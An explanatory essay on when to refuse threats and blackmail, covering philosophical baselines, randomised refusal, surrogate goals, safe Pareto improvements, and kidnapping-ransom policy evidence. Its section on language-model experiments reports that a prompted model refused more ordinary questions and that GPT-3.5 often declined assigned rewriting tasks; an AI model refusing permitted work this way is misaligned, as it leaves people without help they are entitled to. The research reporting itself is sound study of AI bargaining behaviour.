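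But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

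The same rule can also select the usual course of events as the baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that he also perform a disagreeable task. If morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs, his proposal is an offer relative to the moral baseline. Nozick considered it a threat, because the addict could normally expect the dose for $20 alone.

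Other philosophers tried to settle on one baseline. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines diverge, they should matter in every case. But most customers would prefer free electricity, so by this standard a power company threatens them when it proposes to cut off anyone who doesn't pay. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline throughout, so that a proposal is a threat if the proposer will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. Harry Frankfurt objected to relying on the usual course of events. According to the teaching notes *Coercion* (2026), he pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

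Wertheimer's account helps a court decide whether a contract is binding. It is less useful to a recipient deciding whether to refuse a demand, because the demand can violate her rights even if no policy of hers would have prevented it. Nozick's approach has a similar limitation. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* classes it as "coercee-focused" because it explains coercion by how the recipient's situation changes. A policy of refusal works by changing what the threatener does, so the recipient also needs to know why he made the demand.

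### Why the payoffs don't reveal the difference

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, begins with a definition much like Nozick's. In blackmail, another person's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse than the default, and that person prefers one of them. In trade, the options are better than the default. The opening post then raises the problem that by the time you have to choose, the default is no longer available, and the remaining payoffs don't show what it was.

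Suppose a woman can either have a car and be $5,000 poorer, or keep her money and have no car. She might be a customer at a dealership, or she might already own the car and face an extortionist who has put a bomb in it. Her two options are the same in both cases. Without a default outcome to compare against, the author remarks, the extortionist's restraint looks like "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

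The author suggests that blackmail may be a feeling rather than a property of the decision problem. Something may feel like blackmail only because your mind has already concluded, by some process you don't understand, that you shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice "don't respond to blackmail" is much less helpful than it sounds, because you have to recognize blackmail by an intuition that nobody has explained.

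One reader replied that the important fact is that a blackmail victim would rather nobody made the proposal. She can commit herself to a response that would leave the blackmailer worse off for making it, and he then won't make it. A monopolist can also commit himself to harsh terms, but he wants the trade to happen, so he has to leave the other side some gain.

The author objected that he would also rather have free internet access from the Flying Spaghetti Monster than a bill from a provider, and asked why a world without the blackmailer's demand matters to the decision when a world with free internet doesn't. Another reader answered that blackmail takes effort, so a blackmailer has no incentive to target someone who won't pay, whereas no company has an incentive to give free service to people who won't pay. This is a good answer, because the relevant alternative is the one that a policy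 of refusing would bring about. To identify it, the victim has to know how the other party would respond to her policy.

The author later proposed that you are being blackmailed when the right response is the one that makes your situation as improbable as possible. A reader objected that this also describes the blackmailer. Someone who threatens to set off a nuclear bomb commits himself to an act that would ruin him in order to make refusal less likely. The definition fits both sides when each is choosing a policy, so it can't determine which should give way.

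### Would he have prepared the harm anyway?

Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings is closer to what a refuser needs. If a landowner warns a trespasser that he will call the police, ignoring the warning brings on the harm without discouraging future warnings. But a threat can look like a warning if one considers only what the speaker would do from now on. Once the blackmailer has deposited $8,000 with his accomplice, he would rather publish the letters than back down.

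To avoid this mistake, the victim has to consider whether he would still have prepared the harm if he had expected no concession from her. Let *N* be how well off she would have been if he had expected none from the start, and *R* how well off she will be if she refuses now. He is making a threat if *R* is lower than *N*. One of the LessWrong readers suggested almost the same test, which was to imagine what the other person would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives.

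| Proposal | If the proposer had expected no concession | If the recipient refuses now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kidnapper demands a ransom | He seizes nobody | He kills the hostage | Threat |
| A union will strike unless pay rises | Most members keep working | They stop work | Usually a threat |
| A claimant offers to settle a lawsuit | He sues only if the case is worth bringing | He goes to court | Depends on the case |
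| A seller will walk away unless she gets her lowest price | She keeps the goods | She keeps the goods | Offer |
| Parfit's driver wants a reward | She drives on | She drives on | Offer |

Even a kidnapper's demand is clearly a threat only if he kidnapped for money. Suppose he seized a man out of revenge, intending to kill him, and thought of a ransom afterwards. A reputation for never paying would not have protected the family, and the ransom is now their only chance to save him. By the strategic test this is an offer, though most people would call it a threat. The test helps an agent judge when refusal can help, but a demand it classes as an offer can still be monstrous.

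In the lawsuit, whether the claimant is making a threat or an offer depends on the strength of his claim. Suppose he has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. He expects to gain $40,000 by suing, so he would sue even with no hope of a settlement. The defendant expects to lose $80,000 at trial, so both are better off if they settle for any amount in between. A claimant with only a 10% chance of winning expects to lose $10,000 by suing. He files the suit only because he hopes the defendant will settle, so he is making a threat.

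Now suppose this second claimant has already spent $15,000 of his $20,000. Going to trial will cost him another $5,000 and win him $10,000 on average, so he would continue even if he knew the defendant would never settle. A defendant who considers only what the claimant would do from now on will mistake the threat for a warning. Refusing to settle is now expensive for her, but a reputation for refusing would have kept him from filing.

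Strikes are harder to classify. If a worker earns $650 a week and could earn $700 elsewhere, he would leave even with no hope of a raise, and telling his employer so is a warning. If he earns $800, stopping work costs him money and he does it only to get a raise, so telling his employer he will stop is a threat, although many people would say he has every right to stop work. An employer who locks out profitable workers to force them to accept lower pay is making a threat for the same reason. A LessWrong reader noted that when firefighters strike, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering people. If both sides refuse to give in to whatever the test classifies as a threat, neither will give way.

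The seller's case is less clear when she asks for more than her lowest price. Suppose she would accept $60 for a lamp but holds out for $90 because she thinks the buyer will pay it. If she had expected him never to go above $60, she would have sold it at that price, so ordinary haggling counts as a threat. So does the merchant's price rise, unless his costs have gone up. How to respond to an unfair split of the gains from trade is a separate problem, and a flat refusal can prevent a trade that both sides want.

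Parfit's driver is making an offer if she is selfish, because she would have left behind a traveller who couldn't pay. By a moral baseline she may well be making a threat, since she ought to rescue him. If she is kind, and would have taken him home for nothing had she thought he would never pay, her demand is a threat. LessWrong readers discussed a similar case, in which someone asks for $1,000 to save a drowning child. This seems like blackmail from a decent person, but it is a trade if the person is indifferent to the child. One reader noted that this gives people a reason to become callous, so that their threats can pass for offers. Parfit's traveller will also die if he refuses to pay a selfish driver because he mistakes her for a kind one.

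A threatener can also hide his part in the harm. In another LessWrong example, a man tells a woman that he has discovered someone else's plan to hurt her and can prevent it for a fee. If this is true, he is selling protection that she may want and, like the sender of the termite letter, has arranged no harm himself. If he arranged the attack, he did so only because he expected her to pay.

### How far back should the victim look?

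The answer can also depend on how far back one looks. On the day of the proposal, Nozick's slave owner would beat the slave whether or not he expected the slave to perform the task, so the proposal is an offer. But if the owner would never have begun the beatings without expecting them to make his slaves obey, they are part of a larger threat.

David Zimmerman, a philosopher who thinks that some offers are coercive, describes an employer who pays starving islanders a pittance and prevents them from building boats to leave. The job is better than starvation. But if the employer had expected nobody to work for him, he would have had no reason to stop them from building boats, so his proposal is a threat when judged from before he made that decision. A policy of refusing would benefit the islanders only if he could learn of it before he decided to trap them.

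One LessWrong reader worried that a policy of ignoring blackmail would require people to ignore the law, since the state doesn't build prisons and put people in them by default. Another suggested reserving the word "blackmail" for threats that social conventions don't legitimise. The strategic test doesn't need this exception. Insofar as the state punishes theft only to deter it, the law contains a threat, but the state makes that threat to everyone, so a would-be thief known to ignore threats is no less likely to face punishment. The break-even condition for refusal therefore fails, and she should obey whenever the expected punishment outweighs what she would gain by stealing.

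### Gauthier's starting point for bargaining

Gauthier faced the baseline problem in bargaining. He hoped to derive morality from the terms that rational people would agree on. Bargainers usually divide what they gain compared with having no agreement, so if they may use force beforehand, the strong can get better terms by first making everyone else worse off. Gauthier therefore excluded gains from predation and required that, before bargaining, nobody worsen another's situation except to avoid worsening their own. His test for worsening was, roughly, whether the other person would have been better off if the two had never interacted.

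Suppose the slave owner would have 10 units of food and the slave 5 if they lived apart. If the owner beats the slave, the owner gets 15 and the slave gets 1. If the slave worked willingly, they could produce 18 between them. That is 2 more than they get with the beatings, and splitting the gain equally gives the owner 16 and the slave 2. Gauthier would instead measure the gain from what they would have apart. The gain is then 3, and splitting it equally gives the owner 11.5 and the slave 6.5.

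Gauthier's baseline has the advantage that years of beatings don't improve the owner's terms. But the owner already gets 15, so he has no reason to accept 11.5. If the slave refuses any deal that starts from the beatings, he may stay at 1 when he could have had 2. Gauthier accepted that the weaker party may then acquiesce in terms that are less than fair. He also conceded that his argument assumes the parties are equally rational, and that a large advantage in technology upsets this assumption.

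He had two reasons for keeping threats out of the bargain. The first was that a threatener would have nothing to gain by carrying out his threat if the parties failed to agree. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, which depends on people being able to adopt useful dispositions and act on them even to their own disadvantage. A threatener could likewise adopt a disposition to carry out his threats.

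Gauthier's other, more persuasive reason is that carrying out threats hurts both sides, so rational people would agree in advance to do without them. But a slave owner who knows that he will never be a slave has little reason to agree. He can commit to accepting only deals based on past predation just as easily as the slave can commit to rejecting them. Gauthier would need a further argument for why the slave's commitment should prevail, and his appeals to impartiality will not move an owner who cares only about his own share. A refuser can use the baseline to decide which terms to hold out for, but that doesn't make the other side adapt to her.

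### Threats against someone else

Some threats harm the victim only because she cares about other people. In *Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022), a mugger asks the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham for £10 and says he will cut off his own finger if Bentham refuses. He denies that this is a threat and says he is simply a man who keeps his word. Bentham worries about encouraging imitators, so the mugger promises to keep the payment secret and raises the stakes to two fingers. Bentham pays because he believes he ought to do whatever produces the most good, and two fingers are worth more than £10.

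The mugger is plainly making a threat by the strategic test, because he would have no reason to promise to hurt himself if he expected nothing for it. Bentham has already turned him away once when the mugger notices a utilitarian pin on Bentham's lapel and asks for the £10. Bentham later stops wearing the pin because it has become too expensive. By then, some supposed utilitarians have refused the mugger, and he has had to have his fingers sewn back on.

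Bentham also revises his moral theory to ignore any harm that the victim can still avoid, which includes the loss of the mugger's finger. The mugger then makes a binding arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger can no longer prevent this, so the harm counts again. Bentham could also ignore harms that the victim could have avoided earlier, but then he would have no reason to save someone who was drowning after freely entering a pond. The strategic test separates the two cases because the drowning person didn't enter the water to get money from Bentham.

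Finally, Bentham adds a rule against any act that would leave him open to "blatant muggings, threats, or blackmail". The mugger asks what a mugging is, and Bentham answers that he knows one when he sees one. His rule relies on intuition for the hard step of recognizing a threat, which is the difficulty raised on LessWrong.

Even with a good definition, refusal is harder to justify for an impartial victim than for a selfish one, because an impartial victim loses less by paying and still counts the harm in full. Suppose Bentham considers a lost finger as bad as wasting £10,000. If he treated the £10 as a complete loss, refusing would be the better policy as long as the mugger threatened fewer than one refuser in 1,000 by mistake. But Bentham also cares about the mugger's welfare. If the £10 would do only £2 less good in the mugger's pocket than in his own, refusing is better only if the mugger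 mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in 5,000.

A man who says he will kill himself unless someone gives him $20 presents the same problem with higher stakes. He may have picked a stranger who seems soft-hearted, and would not be considering suicide if nobody paid. In that case he is making a threat, which he would not make to someone known to refuse. Or he may be desperate and intend to kill himself whatever the stranger's policy is, unless the money gives him some relief. Then he is giving a warning, and a policy of refusing would not deter him.

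The stranger can't easily tell whether the man is desperate or an extortionist, and one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose she would give up $1,000,000 to save his life, and that a man who is only after money always recognises a refuser and leaves her alone. A policy of paying costs her $20 in either case, but a desperate man dies if her policy is to refuse. Refusing is better only if fewer than one in 50,000 such men are desperate. She may have a third option, which is to stay with him and call for help without handing over the money. This gives a desperate man a chance to live and an extortionist no reason to try her again.

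## Are there policies between always paying and never paying?

A threatener who expects to lose money on average has no reason to make a threat, even if some of his victims pay. A victim can therefore deter him without refusing every time, as long as she refuses often enough.

### Refusing some of the time

Let *D* be what the threatener gains when the victim pays, after any cost of making the demand, and *k* what he loses when she refuses and he carries out the threat. If she pays with probability *p*, he can expect

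*p* × *D* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

This is a loss whenever

*p* < *k* / (*D* + *k*)

If *D* and *k* are both $1,000, the limit is one half. If the victim pays 49% of the time, the threatener loses $20 per threat on average, so he does better to leave her alone, just as he would if she always refused. The two policies have different results when he threatens her anyway, by mistake or because he threatens everyone. If the harm to her is $10,000, she loses all of it if she always refuses, but $5,590 on average if she pays 49% of the time.

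The saving is larger when a refusal costs the threatener a lot. The table applies the limit to the earlier cases:

| | He gains if she pays | He loses if she refuses | She can pay just under | Her loss per threat if she always refuses | Her average loss per threat at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The private letters | $9,000 | $6,000 | 40% | $100,000 | $64,000 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 60% | $150 million | $120 million |
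| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | $1,000,000 | about $2,000 |

In mechanical blackmail, one refusal in a thousand wipes out the blackmailer's profit from the other 999 victims. Always refusing beats always paying only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers. But paying 99.9% of the time beats always paying even if she threatens almost half of the people who follow this policy. With the private letters, sometimes paying raises the mistake rate below which a policy beats always paying only from 10% to about 16%.

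Randomising works only if the threatener can predict the probability but not the outcome. If he can predict the outcome, he threatens her only when she is going to pay. With *D* at $1,000 and a payment rate of 49%, he then takes $490 from her on average, whereas he would take nothing from someone who always refused. She should therefore randomise after the demand arrives, by a method he can't simulate. If a program relies on a predictable random number generator, anyone who has copied its code can predict when it will pay.

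The threatener also has to know that the victim really randomises. If she has answered 100 demands in public and her true rate of paying is 49%, her record could easily show anything from 39 to 59 payments, and he would profit from a rate of 59%. Few people ever answer that many demands. The policy is better suited to a program whose code others can read, or to an insurer that lets outsiders audit its draws. If the draw comes up "refuse", the victim must not draw again, because the threatener could foresee that too.

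Finally, she needs to know what a refusal costs him. If it costs him $500 instead of the $1,000 she assumed, her rate of 49% gives him an average profit of $235 per threat. To be safe, she has to choose a rate that deters the threatener with the lowest plausible costs, which here means paying less than a third of the time. If she knows nothing about his costs, she should always refuse. If he enjoys doing the harm so much that he gains from a refusal, no rate will deter him.

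Randomising doesn't settle which party should adapt to the other, either. In the earlier game between policies, against a threatener who always threatens and follows through, a victim who pays just under five times in six loses 2.5 on average, compared with 10 if she always refuses and 1 if she always pays. Her policy is still a commitment that the threatener may ignore, but when he does, she loses much less than if she always refused.

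### Accepting an unfair split

Bargainers can use the same method when they disagree about how to divide a gain. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who accepts anything will get very low offers from a proposer who knows this. If she rejects everything below $5, the proposer does best by offering $5, but they both get nothing whenever he offers even slightly less.

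*Probabilistic Negotiation* presents a solution by Yudkowsky. If the fair share is $5 and the proposer wants to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so asking for $6 gains him nothing. The same calculation gives a probability for any unfair offer:

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder expects about | Average amount destroyed |
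|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Yudkowsky would have the responder set her chance of accepting a little further below the limit as the offers get worse, so that a greedier proposer expects less. She only needs to make sure that he doesn't profit from an unfair offer, not to punish him, since he may have made an honest mistake about what is fair.

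This rule and the rule for threats are versions of one formula. If *F* is what the other side would get from a fair outcome, she accepts his terms with a probability below

(*F* + *k*) / (*D* + *k*)

In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer is rejected loses only the deal, so *k* is zero and the limit is *F* / *D*. A blackmailer's fair gain, *F*, is zero, so the limit is the one for threats. Applying the formula therefore requires a baseline for measuring gains.

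The rule helps with the seller who would accept $60 for her lamp but holds out for $90. If the buyer would pay up to $100, they have $40 to divide, and an equal split puts the price at $80. At $90 the seller would gain $30 instead of her fair share of $20, so the buyer accepts with a probability just under two thirds. The rule also helps Ann and Bob, whose commitments to different standards of fairness left them with no deal. If Ann proposes 67 points each, Bob accepts with a probability just under 75%. If Bob proposes 50 for Ann and 100 for himself, Ann accepts with a probability just under two thirds. Neither gains by insisting on a self-serving standard, and they usually reach a deal.

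Some waste remains. An earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gave the underlying principle of accepting an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. According to the reference article *ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can avoid all waste without giving other agents an incentive to misrepresent themselves.

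The rule also assumes that both sides know how much there is to divide. If the lamp's seller convinces the buyer that she can't go below $80, a price of $90 looks like an equal split and he always accepts it. The rule doesn't stop her from gaining by lying about her costs in this way. People seem to follow something like the rule without calculating. *Ultimatum game* reports that people in experiments almost always accept $5 out of $10, and reject offers more often the further they fall below $5.

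### Making exceptions

A victim might prefer to refuse most threats but pay to prevent disasters. Suppose the victim of the private letters decides to pay only if publication would do her more than $500,000 of harm. The blackmailer's present letters would do $100,000, so he gets nothing for them. But if another $4,000 of digging would turn up something bad enough, he can still clear $5,000. Her exception gives him a reason to prepare five times as much harm. Such an exception is safe only if threateners can't reach the level of harm at which she pays, or would have to spend more to reach it than they could collect.

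The limit on how often she can pay depends on how much he loses if she refuses, not on the harm to her. If publishing the worse letters would expose him to a prison sentence that he considers as bad as losing $90,000, she can pay almost 91% of the time without making the threat profitable. If publishing them would be no worse for him than before, she has to pay less than 40% of the time.

She could also make an exception for small demands. Sending a demand costs this blackmailer $1,000, so she can always pay demands of up to $1,000 without giving him a profit, as long as each new demand costs him another $1,000.

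If she refuses only threateners who seem to have predicted her response, a careful blackmailer will still want to look indiscriminate, and he would spend up to $9,000 on the disguise. She can remove that incentive by paying apparently indiscriminate blackmailers just under 40% of the time. But a genuine mass mailer who follows through then costs her $64,000 on average, when paying him would have cost $10,000. Some advocates of randomised refusal accept this loss and recommend ignoring how the threatener reasons. They would respond to a threat carved into a stone as they would to a calculating blackmailer, so that nobody can gain by making threats as unthinkingly as a stone would.

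### Giving threats a harmless target

Under all these policies, threateners still carry out some threats, and the victim then suffers the full harm. A surrogate goal is meant to make that harm unimportant. The agent starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that threateners will target that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

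In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats from Bob. She changes her values so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, so this surrogate goal doesn't protect her money. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

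The blackmailer with the private letters might switch targets to save money. If the victim pays half the time, he expects to make $1,500 by threatening to publish. Now suppose the victim hands the decision to a lawyer who is bound by contract to treat a threat to burn money exactly like a threat to publish. The blackmailer can threaten to burn $4,900 of his own cash, slightly less than the $5,000 publishing would cost him. He expects to make $1,550 this way, so he switches. The victim's average loss falls from $55,000 to $5,000, because a refusal no longer leads to publication.

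The lawyer must actually give in as often as before. If he paid only 45% of the time when the blackmailer threatened to burn money, the blackmailer would expect to make $805 and would go back to threatening publication. Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it by targeting what the agent originally cared about. If it made them more attractive, there would be more threats.

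A surrogate goal can be combined with randomised refusal. If the lawyer pays 39% of the time, whether the blackmailer threatens to publish or to burn money, neither threat is profitable. A blackmailer who mistakenly threatens the victim anyway would still rather burn money than publish, so the victim's average loss from his mistake is $3,900 instead of $64,900.

Baumann lists several other requirements. The surrogate goal must not distract the agent in ordinary life, which is why he chose something rare, a sphere of an exact size. Bob must believe that Alice has changed, but once she has, she would rather keep the new goal secret, since it gives people another way to threaten her. Bob might also threaten her life and the sphere together. Baumann suggests having Alice mind larger spheres more, without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes without adding the death threat.

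Threateners also know things about their own costs that the victim doesn't. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this problem. Suppose, for example, that Alice pays half of all demands for $10,000. One threatener would lose $5,000 by carrying out the real threat and $4,000 by making the sphere, so he threatens to make the sphere. Another would lose $2,000 by carrying out the real threat and $6,000 by making the sphere, so he keeps making the real threat. To get him to switch, Alice would have to give in to sphere threats more than 62.5% of the time. The first threatener would then expect to make over $4,750, compared with $2,500 before she had a surrogate goal. Since Alice can't tell the two apart, she can't get both to threaten the sphere without making threats more profitable for the first.

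The new goal may not last, either. An agent that has come to care about platinum spheres has the same reason as before to adopt another surrogate goal to protect them. Yudkowsky considered a similar idea and rejected it for this reason. Baumann thinks the agent could commit itself to keeping its new values. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its values, because it could follow a policy of treating threats involving the spheres as if they mattered.

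### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise surrogate goals to what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that are certain to leave every party at least as well off, however they would have played the original game.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send the army to demand the desert or use it only to defend the country's borders. If both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries don't know what their commissions will choose, but they can change the instructions. They tell the commissions to raise no armies, to send only the country's leader to make a demand, and to treat a clash between the two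 leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions count it | Without armies, as the countries experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference for the countries is that a clash gives each of them 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Whatever that probability is, the countries can't do worse than before.

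Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument depends on two assumptions about how the commissions play. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's new instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise Bobbesia could keep its army and take the desert from an unarmed Aliceland. The commissions must therefore be able to read each other's instructions, as in program games, and be bound by their own.

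Sometimes one party can make the change alone, as Alice does with her sphere. That party could commit to a tough demand instead, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may be ready to resist anything that leaves it worse off, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation, while it has no reason to resist a change that doesn't hurt it.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties pay each other as well. In their version of Chicken, both players get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. One player can also concede, which gives the other 8 and himself nothing. He would never normally do this, because swerving is always better for him. The players agree to play a symbolic game first, by writing "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper,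 and to let the result determine their real moves and payments. This moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3 of the 8 points.

If both write "dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. Without this risk, the symbolic game would have a different structure from the original, and they might play it differently. In computer experiments with randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger. If the players can also sell outsiders a contract that depends on the symbolic result, such improvements exist in almost every game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

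Some improvements require less control over the future. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check afterwards from a player's actions, such as a promise not to use certain options. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation, in which each party submits a program that makes its usual demands. If those demands conflict and the other program is of the same kind, both programs switch to an outcome that is better for both parties. For example, two sides that would have fought a war might instead agree to honour the result of a simulated one.

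Even if a change would benefit everyone, each party may have reasons not to join. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflicts between AI systems, describes three worries in its research agenda:

- The other side may demand more because conflict has become cheap, just as people with insurance may take more risks. One remedy is to join only if the other side's demands are the same as they would be without the agreement.
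- Someone who stays out of the agreement may bargain harder with those who join. The argument for joining has to assume that this won't happen.
- The parties may prefer different improvements, and so have to bargain over which one to adopt.

The agenda also mentions a gap that Oesterheld found in the justification. A change may improve on one way of playing the game without being better than every other strategy available to the parties. A country that was going to leave the matter to its commission gains from the new instructions, but it might have gained more by committing to take the desert before Bobbesia did.

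### Surrogate goals in language models

An agent with a surrogate goal has to respond to a harmless threat as it would have responded to a real one. In experiments published in April 2026, researchers tested whether agents built on language models can do this. The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. The researchers wrote three versions of a threat for each of 101 scenarios. In one scenario, someone threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about a business unless its owner suspends his campaign. In the surrogate version, the threatener says he will burn $100 instead, and in the pointless version, he says he will spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

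The researchers compared four methods:

- a simple prompt telling the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat and then responds to the rewritten version
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

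They sampled 20 responses to each threat. For each scenario, they measured the difference between how often the model gave in to the real threat before the change and how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterward. They squared this difference, corrected it for sampling noise and averaged it over the scenarios. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and the three-step procedure was a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. Neither of the two better methods measurably changed how the models responded to real threats. Training a model on its own responses worked better than training it on responses from a more powerful model.

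The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to test whether the models had become too inclined to prevent it. With the three-step procedure, the models' choices shifted by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With the simple prompt, the shift was a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and more than 10 when they didn't. With fine-tuning, it was about 9. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general tests, apparently because it refused to answer more questions, although GPT-4 did as well as before. Under the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

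The researchers partly created the models' original behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. That would have made the surrogate goal trivial, since a model that refuses every threat already treats both kinds alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones. That instruction made the comparison possible, but as a policy it would reward threateners for making their threats more severe.

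The scenarios were also simple. Each real threat had an obvious harmless counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real victim might respond to negative advertisements with a campaign of her own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for burning money. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might follow the simple prompt more reliably. The experiments had no threatener, so they didn't test whether one would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to burn money. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat.

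## What happens when governments and firms refuse to pay?

Plain refusal is much older than surrogate goals, and both governments and firms have tried it. The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families by law in 1991. Most companies that bring in one well-known response firm after a ransomware attack now refuse to pay.

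These cases can test whether threateners know about and believe policies of refusing to pay, whether they mainly want concessions, and whether they choose victims by how they expect them to respond. The cases can't settle whether a victim who will never face another threat should refuse one that has already arrived, because governments expect more kidnappings and so have a reputation to protect. Kidnappers also rely on announcements, past payments and guesswork rather than simulating their victims' reasoning.

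### Countries that refuse and countries that pay

According to Jenkins (2018), in the RAND review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, the American policy of refusing concessions to hostage-takers began with President Nixon's answer to a question at a press conference. In March 1973 the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news and killed both diplomats and a Belgian official a few hours later.

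Kidnappers have not avoided Americans since then. Jenkins uses a University of Maryland database that lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of British citizens, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. Britain also refuses concessions, while France and Germany reportedly pay. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the think tank New America, covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups took hostage from 2001 to 2016. The most common nationalities were American (225), Italian (148), French (143) and British (137). New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

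These totals are weak evidence either way, because they don't account for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. If there were three times as many Americans as French people in dangerous places, New America's figures would mean that each American faced about half the risk that each French person did.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked at changes over time instead. They estimated how the rate of kidnappings responded when kidnappers won concessions, using a statistical model that treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can jump at certain dates. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries that reportedly pay. For 2001 to 2013, they found that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64%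 to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

Jenkins also reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions in their data:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% of cases | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

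Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from the ten paying countries. Some of those concessions came from other governments, and some from secret American deals over hostages in Lebanon. Even after 2001, the concession rates for "refusers" and "payers" differed by only about one case in eight. The study therefore compares two moderately different rates of giving in, and a kidnapper would have had to remember many cases to notice the difference.

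The estimates for the two European groups also aren't independent, because eight of the ten paying countries belong to the EU. The 87% figure for the United States and Britain is an increase that the model implies they avoided, so nobody could observe it directly. Jenkins calls the findings robust but wants a closer look at other circumstances. For example, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active after 2001 in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

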